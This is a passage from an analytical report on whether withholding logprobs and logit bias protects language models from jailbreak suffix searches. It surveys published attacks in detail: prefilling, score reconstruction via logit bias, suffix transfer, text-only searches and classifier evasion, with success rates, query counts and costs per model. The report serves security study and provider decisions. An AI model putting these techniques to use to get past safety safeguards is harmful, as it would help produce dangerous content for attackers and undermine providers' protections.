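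The formula fails in a simple case. Suppose the property has two equally likely answers, yes and no, and a single reply reveals the answer. The reply carries one bit, and the attacker is certain after one query. The formula says the attacker would need 6.64 queries, or seven in practice. But a yes-or-no property contains at most one bit, so the attacker could never collect 6.64 bits.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that does hold here. For a yes-or-no property with equally likely answers, it gives

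N × I ≥ 1 − h(ε)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty that remains when the attacker is wrong with probability ε. At ε = 0.01 this uncertainty is about 0.08 bits, so the attacker has to collect 0.92 bits rather than 6.64. The guaranteed minimum is then 92 queries at 0.01 bit each, and two queries at 0.5 bit. A provider that trusted the published formula would overestimate its guaranteed margin about sevenfold.

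Kaneko and Baldwin give a separate version for a property with K possible values, N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I. For a yes-or-no property (K = 2), the right-hand side is negative, so this version sets no minimum on N.

The main formula works better as a rule of thumb for weak signals. If a model's replies reveal the answer one time in a hundred and otherwise reveal nothing, each query carries 0.01 bit on average. The attacker's chance of error then falls to 1% after about 390 queries, which is fewer than the 664 the formula gives as a minimum but of the same order. If the model revealed the answer half as often, the attacker would need about twice as many queries, as the formula predicts.

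The formula concerns inferring a property that is already fixed, while an attacker looking for a suffix has to find a string that works. The attacker can usually tell from the reply whether an attempt succeeded. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as something that can be computed from the reply, so logits add no information about success for an attacker who can read it. Logits still sped up their attacks, probably because logits, like the clicks of the combination lock, show which changes to keep while every attempt is still failing.

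The number of attempts a search takes depends on how rare working suffixes are and how well each response guides the next attempt. If one candidate in a million works and the responses give no guidance, the attacker needs about a million attempts. If each response allowed the attacker to rule out half the remaining candidates, about twenty would be enough. The formula includes neither factor, so a provider could not use even a corrected version to estimate how long a search takes.

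### GPT-4o and Claude in 2024

Andriushchenko and colleagues worked with whatever access each model's interface offered, so their results are useful for comparing token probabilities with other kinds of help. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged the reply to deserve the highest possible rating. They concede that a reply with that rating may still be of little use to a criminal. Their attacks combined a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by a search that used logprobs but no gradients, and they report results with and without the search.

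| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | With a search guided by logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | Not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% |

The score-guided search was decisive on the two Llama models and made no difference on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, scores helped even before the search began. The standard prompt never worked, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used logprobs to write the customized prompt that reached a 72% success rate. OpenAI returned only the top 20 logprobs, but the researchers did not find this limit critical because they could usually get the token they were tracking into that list.

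Anthropic's Claude models returned no logprobs, so the same search was impossible. Andriushchenko and colleagues first tried transferring a suffix they had found on GPT-4. It succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests for four of the six Claude models they tested, and on none for Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. They then used prefilling, a feature that let customers write the opening words of the model's reply. This worked on every request for all six models without any search. The Claude 2.1 result is less reliable because about a fifth of the successes the judge reported for that model were false.

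Withholding logprobs thus blocked one method of attack and left two others open. A provider also does not fully control how much logprobs help its attackers, because the suffix found using OpenAI's logprobs transferred to models from a company that had never released logprobs.

Prefilling was, if anything, more useful to an attacker than logprobs, because it made a search unnecessary. Anthropic withdrew it with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although anyone who runs an open-weight model can still prefill its responses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so the 100% success rates were achieved through interface features that these companies' leading models no longer offer. The results are still good evidence that a provider should examine how an attacker could use each feature of its interface, and that hiding one signal may achieve little while a better one is available.

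### The comparison that would settle the worth of scores

None of these experiments on language models changes the attacker's access while keeping everything else the same. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) comes closest. It compares Andriushchenko and colleagues' logprob-based attack with a new one that reads only text replies. With a budget of 200 queries, both attacks succeeded every time on GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models. On GPT-4.1 mini, the text-only attack succeeded on 98% of requests and the logprob-based attack on 56%. An attacker with logprobs can ignore them and use the text-only attack, so having them cannot have made the task harder. The difference must come from the methods, so the experiment does not show how much the logprobs helped.

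A controlled comparison would use one current model, one set of requests and one judge, and change only what the interface returns. It could return text with scores for all tokens, the top 20 or only the top one, text without scores, or only a notice that the request was blocked. Researchers would need to use the best known attack for each level of access, since a weak text-only attack would make hiding scores look more protective than it is. They would count every query, including those used to estimate hidden scores. They would also report success at several query limits, because a provider needs to know how many attacks would succeed before it closed the account.

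Researchers who study image classifiers already work in much this way. *BlackboxBench* (2023) covers 29 query-based attacks in more than 1,600 evaluations, some with scores and some with labels alone. It measures all of them by success rate and by the average and median number of queries. For language models, researchers would also have to run each test with the safeguard classifier on and off, because a blocked request yields no token probabilities.

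When deciding whether to hide token probabilities, providers could weigh the inconvenience to honest developers against how many more queries the best text-only attack needs than the best attack that uses the probabilities.

Anyone with enough hardware could run this comparison on an open-weight model by hiding the scores from the attack, as Brendel and colleagues did with Clarifai's scores. On Claude or GPT-6 Astra, an outside researcher could run only the half without scores. Only the company, or testers it gives the scores to, could run the other half.

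## Whether hidden probabilities can be rebuilt through the interface

A top-k limit hides a token's probability only while the token is outside the top k. In the three-token example, a customer with k set to 2 cannot see the probability of "roof". But some interfaces let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before the model picks one, using a setting called logit bias. A customer who raises the score of "roof" far enough pushes it into the top two, so the interface reports its probability. That probability depends partly on the original score, and the customer knows how large the adjustment was. The value of k still limits how many probabilities a customer sees at once, but any token can be among them.

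A customer can also use the list to learn about a token that never appears on it. Probabilities must add up to one, so changing one token's score slightly alters the probabilities of all the others. The customer can measure these changes if the interface reports logprobs precisely enough.

Logit bias is useful to developers for tasks such as restricting a model to a set of permitted answers or imitating some effects of fine-tuning. Logprobs are useful too, but offering both together caused the problem.

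### What researchers extracted from OpenAI's models

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the two settings to extract part of several commercial models. They wanted to copy weights, not find jailbreaks, but they first had to rebuild complete sets of scores, which someone searching for a suffix would also want.

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a large matrix to produce one logit for every token. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while the first LLaMA models had between 4,096 and 8,192 internal numbers. A few thousand numbers therefore determine all the logits, and a researcher with enough complete sets of logits can work out how many numbers are in the list. This count is the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size. The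 researcher can also use the same data to learn most of what there is to know about the matrix.

OpenAI confirmed that the method found the correct width for all five of its models that the team had permission to attack. The widths of two older models, ada and babbage, were 1,024 and 2,048, and cost $1 and $2 to find. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the team not to publish those widths. The team also extracted the matrices of ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They estimated that the same attack on the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not run it, to keep those weights secure.

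Carlini and colleagues could not determine any matrix exactly, because many different matrices produce identical outputs if the rest of the model changes to match. They also saw no obvious way to extract anything beyond the last layer. The part they extracted could not generate text on its own, and they saw "no immediate practical consequences" of knowing it.

The prices are a poor measure of how hard the attack would be for an outsider. The $4 attack on ada took up to 20 million queries, which a provider would almost certainly notice if it was monitoring its traffic. Because OpenAI had agreed to the experiment, the results don't show whether it would have detected the attack otherwise.

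### What each hidden score cost

Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries they needed to recover each logit under different restrictions. Precision is in bits, and each additional bit halves the possible error. In every row, the customer could adjust scores.

| What the interface returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top logprob only | 6.1 | 1.0 |
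| No logprobs, best method | 18.0 | 3.7 |
| No logprobs, simplest method | 7.2 | 10.0 |

When the interface shows logprobs, recovering a complete set of scores for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That is less than one query per token, because each response shows several logprobs. Without logprobs, it takes about 370,000 queries.

Recovering each logit took four times as many queries when the API returned one logprob instead of five, and about fifteen times as many when it returned none. The top-1 test also limited customers to lowering a token's score by a single fixed step. Carlini and colleagues thought this stricter than any limit a provider would impose in practice, but the scores could still be recovered.

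Stealing a layer requires every token's score for a few thousand prompts, while a suffix search requires the scores of only the few tokens that would open a compliant reply, but for each of thousands of candidate suffixes. The best method without logprobs achieved its low average number of queries per logit by processing many tokens of one prompt together. The simplest method processed tokens one at a time, so its ten queries per logit are probably a better estimate of what a suffix search would need.

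### The minimum number of queries without logprobs

Carlini and colleagues also asked how much better any method could do if the interface returned only a token. Their argument compares the information in a score with the information in a reply:

queries per logit ≥ log₂(B/ε) / log₂(N)

Here B is the range the score may lie in, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and N is the number of tokens whose scores a customer can adjust in one query. OpenAI's interface let a customer adjust the scores of 300 tokens by up to 100 in either direction, so the team set N to 300 and B to 100.

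Suppose the attacker wants each logit to six bits of precision, or within 1/64. A range of 100 then contains 6,400 distinguishable values, so identifying one takes 12.6 bits. Each reply can distinguish between only about 300 tokens, so it provides at most 8.2 bits, and the attacker needs at least about 1.5 queries per logit. The published range runs from 1.53 queries for six bits of precision to 3.57 for 23 bits. For the 18 bits that the best method achieved, the formula gives about 3.0 queries, so the method's 3.7 was close to the minimum.

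Like Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, this argument divides a quantity by the information per query, but here the attacker actually has to collect that quantity. The argument holds only under certain conditions, some of which the provider chooses.

This route works only if customers can adjust scores. Without that setting, an attacker could only estimate a token's probability by counting how often it appears in many replies. A token with a one-in-a-million chance would appear about once in a million replies. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as unrestricted control over how randomly the model picks its tokens, might also leak scores.

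If customers could adjust the whole vocabulary at once, the minimum would fall by half. A provider that allowed only small adjustments would prevent customers from recovering the probabilities of some unlikely tokens, because no permitted adjustment could bring those tokens to the top.

The argument also assumes that each query returns one token and that the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the model picks at random, each reply gives less information about the scores, so the attacker needs more replies.

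The formula's last assumption is that the scores are independent and spread evenly over the range, which Carlini and colleagues call the main unrealistic assumption. Real scores tend to bunch together, and they are far from independent because a few thousand numbers determine all of them. Both facts reduce the information an attacker has to collect. The figure of 1.53 to 3.57 queries is therefore only a rough estimate of how many an attacker needs, and a better method might need fewer.

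### Searches that used rebuilt scores

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) used rebuilt scores to attack a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The interface returned the top five logprobs and accepted adjustments. The attack also used an open-weight model to help choose candidates. The paper tested 574 harmful strings and counted a success only when the model produced the string word for word. The attack obtained 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

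The search accounts for only part of the success. The model tends to continue repetitions in its input, and it produced 28% of the strings from the starting prompt, before any search. When Hayase and colleagues started from random tokens instead, they succeeded with only two of the first 20 strings. About 90% of the prompts produced their string again on a second try, so the results were not fully repeatable.

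Length accounted for most of the failures. The attack used a 20-token prompt and succeeded on 97.9% of strings of that length or shorter. When the team doubled the prompt's length for 39 longer strings on which the attack had failed, it succeeded on all of them, at an average cost of 41 cents.

These percentages are not comparable with the usual attack success rates. Forcing a model to produce an exact string is harder than getting it to comply in its own words. A method that worked well for ordinary jailbreaks produced one of the 574 strings on the open-weight model Vicuna 7B, and suffixes transferred between open-weight models produced none. However, a model can repeat a harmful sentence without giving useful help.

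The scores did not need to be very accurate. Noise in OpenAI's logprobs typically moved the total for one eight-token string by about 0.07. The scores of the best and worst candidates the search kept usually differed by at least 3, so this noise rarely mattered, and six bits of precision would probably have been enough.

*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work from about the same time, with the same kind of access. The researchers tested 50 harmful requests, using up to 25,000 queries for each, and two of them judged whether each reply was clearly harmful and of real use to an attacker. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an average of 40 cents per success, and on 74% for a later version, at 88 cents. On Llama 2 7B, which the researchers treated as if it were available only through OpenAI's interface, the best result was 48%,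 at $1.54.

A text-only attack used for comparison had success rates of 80%, 58% and 4% on the same three models, although another team measured the first and last figures using a slightly different standard of success. Rebuilding the scores therefore helped little on the earlier GPT-3.5 model and a great deal on Llama 2.

Having the weights as well as the scores might not have helped much more. Sitawarin and colleagues tested an improved white-box search on Llama 2 7B, and it forced the intended opening on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without them. The original 2023 method, which uses gradients, did so on 56%. An attacker who can rebuild scores cheaply is therefore less limited by lacking the weights than it might seem, though every attempt still goes through the provider's servers.

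### How OpenAI closed the cheap route

Both attacks relied on features that OpenAI was already withdrawing. Its interface once returned logprobs for the tokens of the prompt as well as the reply, so a customer could put a harmful answer in the prompt and see how likely the model was to write it. Hayase and colleagues say this ended around September 2023. They then had to rebuild the same information token by token, which cost more.

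In early March 2024, OpenAI changed its interface so that logit bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the reported logprobs. Customers noticed within days. One wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the change came on March 3. Another, in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, put it at about March 4 and added that the interface now listed 20 logprobs instead of five.

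The interface changes were meant to prevent copying. Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their attack before publishing it, and they report that both companies changed their interfaces in response. A customer gave the same explanation in the forum thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*. Any protection against suffix searches seems to have been a side effect.

Researchers disagree about how much protection the change gave. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that it made both attacks ineffective. Hayase and colleagues write in the body of their paper that customers could still infer logprobs in May 2024, and that an attack would merely be "significantly more expensive", but in an appendix they call their technique obsolete for OpenAI's models.

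The published attacks relied on adjusted logprobs, so they stopped working as written when these became unavailable after March 2024. Slower methods that need no logprobs could still recover the scores. Carlini and colleagues estimated that access to adjusted logprobs made their own attack about ten times cheaper. If a suffix search lost the same advantage, the 10-cent searches would have cost about a dollar, which would deter very few attackers. The extra queries might deter more of them if the provider monitored query counts.

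That estimate is untested. Neither Hayase and colleagues nor Sitawarin and colleagues ran the more expensive suffix search. Sitawarin and colleagues say that their attack cannot work on an interface that offers neither logprobs nor logit bias, and Hayase and colleagues leave attacks without computable logprobs to future work. Andriushchenko and colleagues are right about the attacks that existed. The claim that a more expensive version would have worked is plausible, but it rests on the cost of rebuilding scores, not on a suffix found that way.

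### What interfaces return now

OpenAI restricted access further when it introduced models that reason before they answer. According to a customer in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, none of these models had returned logprobs, starting with o1-preview in September 2024. The customer who started the thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's answers, and had to stop when they moved to GPT-5 mini.

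OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a "none" setting for reasoning. Customers who used it could get logprobs again, but not reliably. In tests they posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.1 returned up to five per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when asked for more than one. A later test got 20 from GPT-5.4, so the errors looked more like faults than policy.

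OpenAI still withholds logprobs while a GPT-6 model is reasoning, so they are unavailable on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reason. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and can presumably then get logprobs. An attacker therefore can't get logprobs from the strongest model in the family, but may be able to get them from some of the cheaper ones.

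OpenAI gives no reason for the rule in its guide, and the reasons forum users have offered are guesses. Protection against copying would fit the history, but logprobs are also less informative for a reasoning model. The opening of the model's reply depends on the reasoning before it, which differs between attempts, so the prompt alone doesn't determine a single probability of agreement.

Some models still accept logit bias but no longer return logprobs. OpenAI offers adjustments from −100 to 100 on what it calls supported models in Chat Completions, the older of its two main interfaces. One customer tried every setting on a chat version of GPT-5 and reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it accepted logit bias but not logprobs. Carlini and colleagues assumed these conditions in their counting argument, which also requires the model to always choose the top token. An attacker cannot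 force GPT-6 Astra to do this, because the rule that removes logprobs from that model also removes temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens.

Google has restricted logprobs less. In February 2024, according to Sitawarin and colleagues, its PaLM 2 text model was the only well-known model that still returned logprobs for a whole prompt. Google changed its interface after hearing from Carlini and colleagues but kept offering logprobs, and in 2025 Dong was still recommending them to customers of Google's Gemini models. Cohere, a smaller company, went furthest in early 2024 by returning logprobs for the entire vocabulary, so there were no hidden probabilities to rebuild.

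Anthropic offered neither logprobs nor logit bias in February 2024, and its compatibility layer for OpenAI's software still ignores requests for logprobs.

Companies that host open-weight models set their own access limits, but an attacker can bypass them by downloading the weights. These limits protect only what the host has added, such as a private fine-tuned version or a filter.

Filters can also expose scores. OpenAI's moderation model rates text for several kinds of harm, and in 2024 it was free and returned its scores to developers. Hayase and colleagues used these scores to find a single 20-token suffix that got 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings past the model. The search took 2,000 requests of up to 32 texts each. About a third of the full set of strings had passed without any suffix. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering moderation scores with its language models' replies. Developers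 who rely on this feature to block harmful requests should not pass the scores on to users.

### When a top-k limit protects a model

A top-k limit keeps a token's score secret if customers cannot bring the token onto the list and nothing else they see depends on its score. Logit bias breaks the first condition when it affects the reported logprobs. By that standard, showing 20 logprobs that customers cannot influence is safer than showing one that they can. OpenAI may therefore have revealed less after March 2024, even though its list was four times as long.

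Even if the provider removes the adjustment, a customer can still bring a token onto the list by changing the prompt, as Andriushchenko and colleagues usually managed to do. The limit then hides only the probabilities of tokens that remain very unlikely however the customer words the prompt, and a search that starts from a good prompt may not need those.

A provider can keep logprobs for honest developers and still make hidden probabilities harder to rebuild. Carlini and colleagues suggest refusing any query that asks for both logprobs and logit bias, or replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not use. The list would stop their attack and preserve some legitimate uses of logit bias. They also consider adding noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone, and limiting the number of queries with logit bias per prompt, which requires the provider to track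 every customer's requests.

Even perfect scores only guide the search for a working suffix, and they may not measure quite the right thing. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, most successful jailbreaks never produced the opening words whose probability the search was trying to raise. On Llama 2 7B, the same attack failed on about half of the requests, even with accurate scores and 25,000 queries for each request.

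## What attacks achieve with text replies alone

An attacker who sees only text can tell whether an attempt worked, but usually not how close a failed attempt came. Suppose one suffix makes a model comply once in 100,000 tries and a better one makes it comply once in 1,000. An attacker who could see the relevant token probabilities could tell them apart with one query each. With text alone, 50 tries of the better suffix would all be refused 95% of the time, making it look no better than the worse one. The attacker would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the better suffix work at least once.

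UK AISI describes the same difficulty with safeguard classifiers. If a classifier flags every attempt, an attacker can't tell whether a change made the attempt slightly better. A chat model's replies can reveal more, but only if its refusals vary. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that adjusts its prompts according to the target's replies. It succeeded on 92% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 38.5% and 16% on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. The researchers suggest that the gpt-oss models' very uniform refusals gave the attack too little to learn from. Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a request, still succeeded on 92% and 71% of requests on those two models. Uniform refusals therefore seem to hinder attacks that adapt to replies more than attacks that vary requests at random.

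### Searches for unreadable suffixes

Jawad, Chenik and Brunel (2024), in *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA*, showed that a search using only the model's text replies could find nonsense suffixes, but it needed thousands of queries for each harmful request. They tested 50 requests and allowed up to 30,000 queries for each. The attack, QROA, succeeded on 92% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% on GPT-4o mini. On the open-weight models Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 84% and 24%. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate had already reached 24% after 5,000 queries, so allowing another 25,000 added only 20 percentage points.

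These figures make the suffixes look more reliable than they were. Jawad and colleagues counted a request as a success if the best suffix worked in at least 20% of trials, so an attacker might need about five tries to get one harmful answer. They judged replies with a small language model trained to recognize harmful ones, and used the same model to guide the search. The search may therefore have favored suffixes whose replies the model wrongly judged harmful, although the researchers also checked results by hand and with GPT-4o. All the target models date from 2024 or earlier.

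An attacker can run one search and use the resulting suffix on many requests. Jawad and colleagues also looked for a single suffix that worked on 20 requests, then tried it on 50 new ones. By the same 20% standard, it worked on 92% of the new requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 68% on GPT-4 Turbo and 44% on GPT-4o mini. On GPT-4o mini, the shared suffix did as well as a separate search for every request.

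*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, from October 2025, describes a text-only search that needed far fewer queries. It tested the search on 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries for each. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini judged whether the replies contained harmful content. This is a looser standard than the one used by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who required the highest possible rating.

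| Model | Success before the search | Success after the search | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 40% | 79.3 |

The researchers write that they reached at least 98% success on all models, but they reached only 40% on Claude Sonnet 4, the newest model in the table. If the 60% of searches that failed on that model each used all 200 queries, they alone would have raised the average to 120, so the reported average of 79.3 must leave out at least some of them. If it leaves out all of them, the attacker spent about 380 queries per success.

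The searches in the table had an advantage because they began from detailed prompts that Andriushchenko and colleagues had written for particular models. Searches that began from a random suffix still succeeded on every request on Llama 3.1 70B, using 16.6 queries on average. On Claude Sonnet 3.5, the success rate fell to 78% and the average rose to 27.9 queries.

The table omits GPT-4o mini, which the researchers say consistently refused during jailbreak attempts and gave them no usable signal. The table may therefore leave out the kind of model on which the method fails. Jawad and colleagues' slower search did find suffixes for GPT-4o mini, using up to 30,000 queries per request.

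The October 2025 study also concludes that more capable models are easier to attack in this way. The larger Llama model did take fewer queries to attack than the smaller one. But Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to attack than Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a newer model can be both more capable and better defended.

Another experiment in the study suggests that attacks still work less well with text replies than with logprobs. The researchers altered pictures to make a model misidentify what was in them. On GPT-4o mini, they succeeded with 50.8% of pictures using text replies and 87.7% using logprobs. Logprobs gave the better result on five of the six models that offered them. The gap may be different for suffixes, because pixels are easier to adjust gradually than tokens.

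### Readable suffixes and bare notices of a block

A search can also produce readable suffixes. *GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, trained a language model to write suffixes that read as ordinary prose. The attack was tested on seven commercial models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Within ten tries per request, its success rate ranged from 32% of requests on Claude 3 Haiku to 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o at 47%.

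The whole attack took between 1,664 and 2,376 queries on each OpenAI model, and it cost from 7 cents for GPT-4o mini to $4.41 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Basani and Zhang also needed data-center GPUs to train and run their own model, which would add to an attacker's costs.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported an attack on two deployed safeguard classifiers. The attack needed only notices that a query had been blocked. It took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost $210 to $330 per classifier, using accounts exempt from bans.

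### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

Jawad and colleagues report a 92% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting a request as a success if the search found a suffix that works at least one time in five. Basani and Zhang report 41% on the same model, counting a request as a success if at least one of ten tries worked. Jawad and colleagues' attack could send up to 30,000 queries per request, while Basani and Zhang's sent about 2,400 in total. The two teams also used different requests. The figures therefore don't show which attack is better.

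Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found similar problems within single papers. In one published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a new attack scored 89% and a white-box suffix search scored 31%. But the new attack was scored on the best of 392 replies to each request, while the suffix search was scored on one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

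Repeating the same request can look like a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made the replies very random. They got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with the same model and number of requests.

The two results came from different judges. Many of the requests were also mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and the earlier study found that 31% worked on the first try without any jailbreak. Plain repetition would probably do worse on more dangerous requests. Repetition also depends on control over randomness, which GPT-6 Astra's customers don't have. But a researcher who gives an attack many tries should still show that it does better than repeating the same request.

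Judges introduce errors of their own. Chouldechova and colleagues express the success rate that a judge will report, on average, as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose an attack really works on half of the requests for each of two models. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 on the first model's replies, it reports 60%. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second model's replies, it reports 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, yet the second one looks safer.

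The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Basani and Zhang scored the same attack on Llama 3 8B in three ways. A search for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 1%, the established AI judge StrongREJECT gave 34%, and their own AI judge gave 71%. When they read the replies, they found that the phrase search had missed harmful answers that came with a warning, so 1% is too low. The 71% may be too high, because their judge had also guided the attack.

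Chouldechova and colleagues warn that a nonsense suffix can make a model write a garbled or invented answer, which a judge may then count as harmful. If so, published success rates exaggerate how well nonsense suffixes work compared with readable jailbreaks.

### How attacks rank with equal numbers of queries

He and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving eleven attacks the same number of queries and the same judge. They counted every reply from the target, including refusals and blocked requests. The main test used 200 harmful requests and five models, with up to 100 queries per request.

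The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of queries and the target model. After five queries on Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack in which another language model writes and revises the prompts, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 queries, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. On GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 queries, by 85.0% to 54.5%.

Simple attacks did surprisingly well. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed handwritten templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across the five models and never needed more than eight queries. Of the seven attacks that used another language model, only ReNeLLM did better, averaging 98.7% with about four queries per request.

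He and colleagues also tested newer commercial models, with 100 requests and a limit of 20 queries for each. GPT-4o was the judge, and only its highest rating counted as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

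The older attacks were generally less effective on these models. Under the same judge and the same limit, CodeAttack had succeeded on 86% and 76% of requests on the two gpt-oss models. But ReCode, a new attack that He and colleagues designed after seeing how the others performed, succeeded on most requests on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaging about seven queries on each. Providers had about two years to train their models against some of the older attacks, but no time to prepare for ReCode. Low success rates for well-known attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model is secure.

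Query counts leave out the price of each query, the labor of writing templates and the use of a second model. ReNeLLM needed few queries to the target, but on GPT-5 it called its helper model an average of 26 times per request. In these tests the helper was a small open-weight model, which an attacker could run privately.

None of the eleven attacks searches for a nonsense suffix. The study therefore shows how readily attackers who see only text replies can jailbreak a model by other means, but not how well a suffix search would do with the same number of queries.

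### Whether text-only attackers need nonsense suffixes

An attacker who wants a harmful answer has no reason to care whether the prompt is nonsense or readable, and people or language models can write readable jailbreaks directly.

Nasr and colleagues describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and routinely worse than expert humans. They ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. The results they describe in most detail concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, so the competition is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Some of the defenses they tested were meant to stop jailbreaks. Against one of these, an automated attack that wrote readable prompts did at least as well as a white-box search that used gradients, succeeding 98% of the time compared with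 96%.

UK AISI reports that people spent more than 3,700 hours testing Anthropic's classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. But it considers a main model's refusals much easier to get past than the classifiers around it. A text-only attacker is therefore most likely to need an automated search when facing a strong classifier.

Readable prompts are also less conspicuous. A filter that looks for improbable sequences of words can detect many nonsense suffixes, but it is much less useful against ordinary prose. Basani and Zhang asked 52 people, mostly university students, which prompts looked like attempts to get around a model's safeguards. About 10% picked the prompts from *GASP*, and more picked prompts from two older search methods. A safeguard classifier that judges meaning may still catch a readable prompt.

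An attacker can generate a nonsense suffix automatically, without any talent for persuasion, and may be able to reuse it on many requests, as Jawad and colleagues did. But attackers can also automate and reuse readable prompts. CodeAttack's templates, for example, work on many requests, and its users don't need to search.

Withholding logprobs makes nonsense suffixes harder to find, but attackers still have an easier way to jailbreak the model. The evidence that attackers can find nonsense suffixes from text replies alone comes mainly from Jawad and colleagues and the October 2025 study. The newest model in their jailbreak tests is Claude Sonnet 4.

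### What a text-only search requires

Jawad and colleagues needed thousands of queries for each request, while the October 2025 search averaged fewer than 100 on every model. These low averages depend partly on a good starting prompt and a target that provides useful feedback.

Money is rarely the main obstacle. Basani and Zhang spent less than five dollars per model on queries, and even UK AISI's attacks on strong classifiers cost a few hundred dollars each.

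An attacker needs less skill if a suitable attack already exists. Jawad and colleagues published their code, as did Basani and Zhang, so others can repeat their attacks with much less expertise than it took to invent them. UK AISI, which withheld its code, needed months to develop an attack that worked on well-defended systems.

An attacker must also be able to keep querying the model after many refusals. A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words, so a search that takes 10,000 queries may send the same request 10,000 times, giving a provider that monitors its traffic many chances to notice. Readable jailbreaks can disguise the request and often need only a few tries.

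To find out whether text-only attackers can still recover nonsense suffixes, researchers would have to test a current model such as GPT-6 Astra with its usual safeguards switched on. They would compare the best text-only suffix search with simply repeating the request, prompts written by another language model and prompts written by skilled people. Every method would get the same harmful requests and the same query limits, perhaps 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 per request. The suffix search would start from random tokens, so that its success could not be due to a good handwritten prompt. People would check a sample of the judge's decisions for each method separately, in case the judge made more mistakes with nonsense suffixes.

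If the suffix search did no better than plain repetition, that would mean text replies don't provide enough feedback to find a suffix. If it succeeded but needed thousands of queries where readable prompts needed 20, attackers could find a suffix, but few would have a reason to try.

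## Whether suffixes found on open-weight models work on API-only models

Hiding logprobs and limiting queries does not slow a search on a downloaded model. The protection these measures give an API-only model therefore depends partly on how often suffixes found on downloaded models transfer to it.

Even unreliable transfer can help an attacker who has many suffixes. If each suffix independently has a 5% chance of working on a given request, an attacker who tries 59 has a 95% chance that at least one works. A provider therefore needs to know how often a single suffix transfers, but researchers often report how often at least one of several does.

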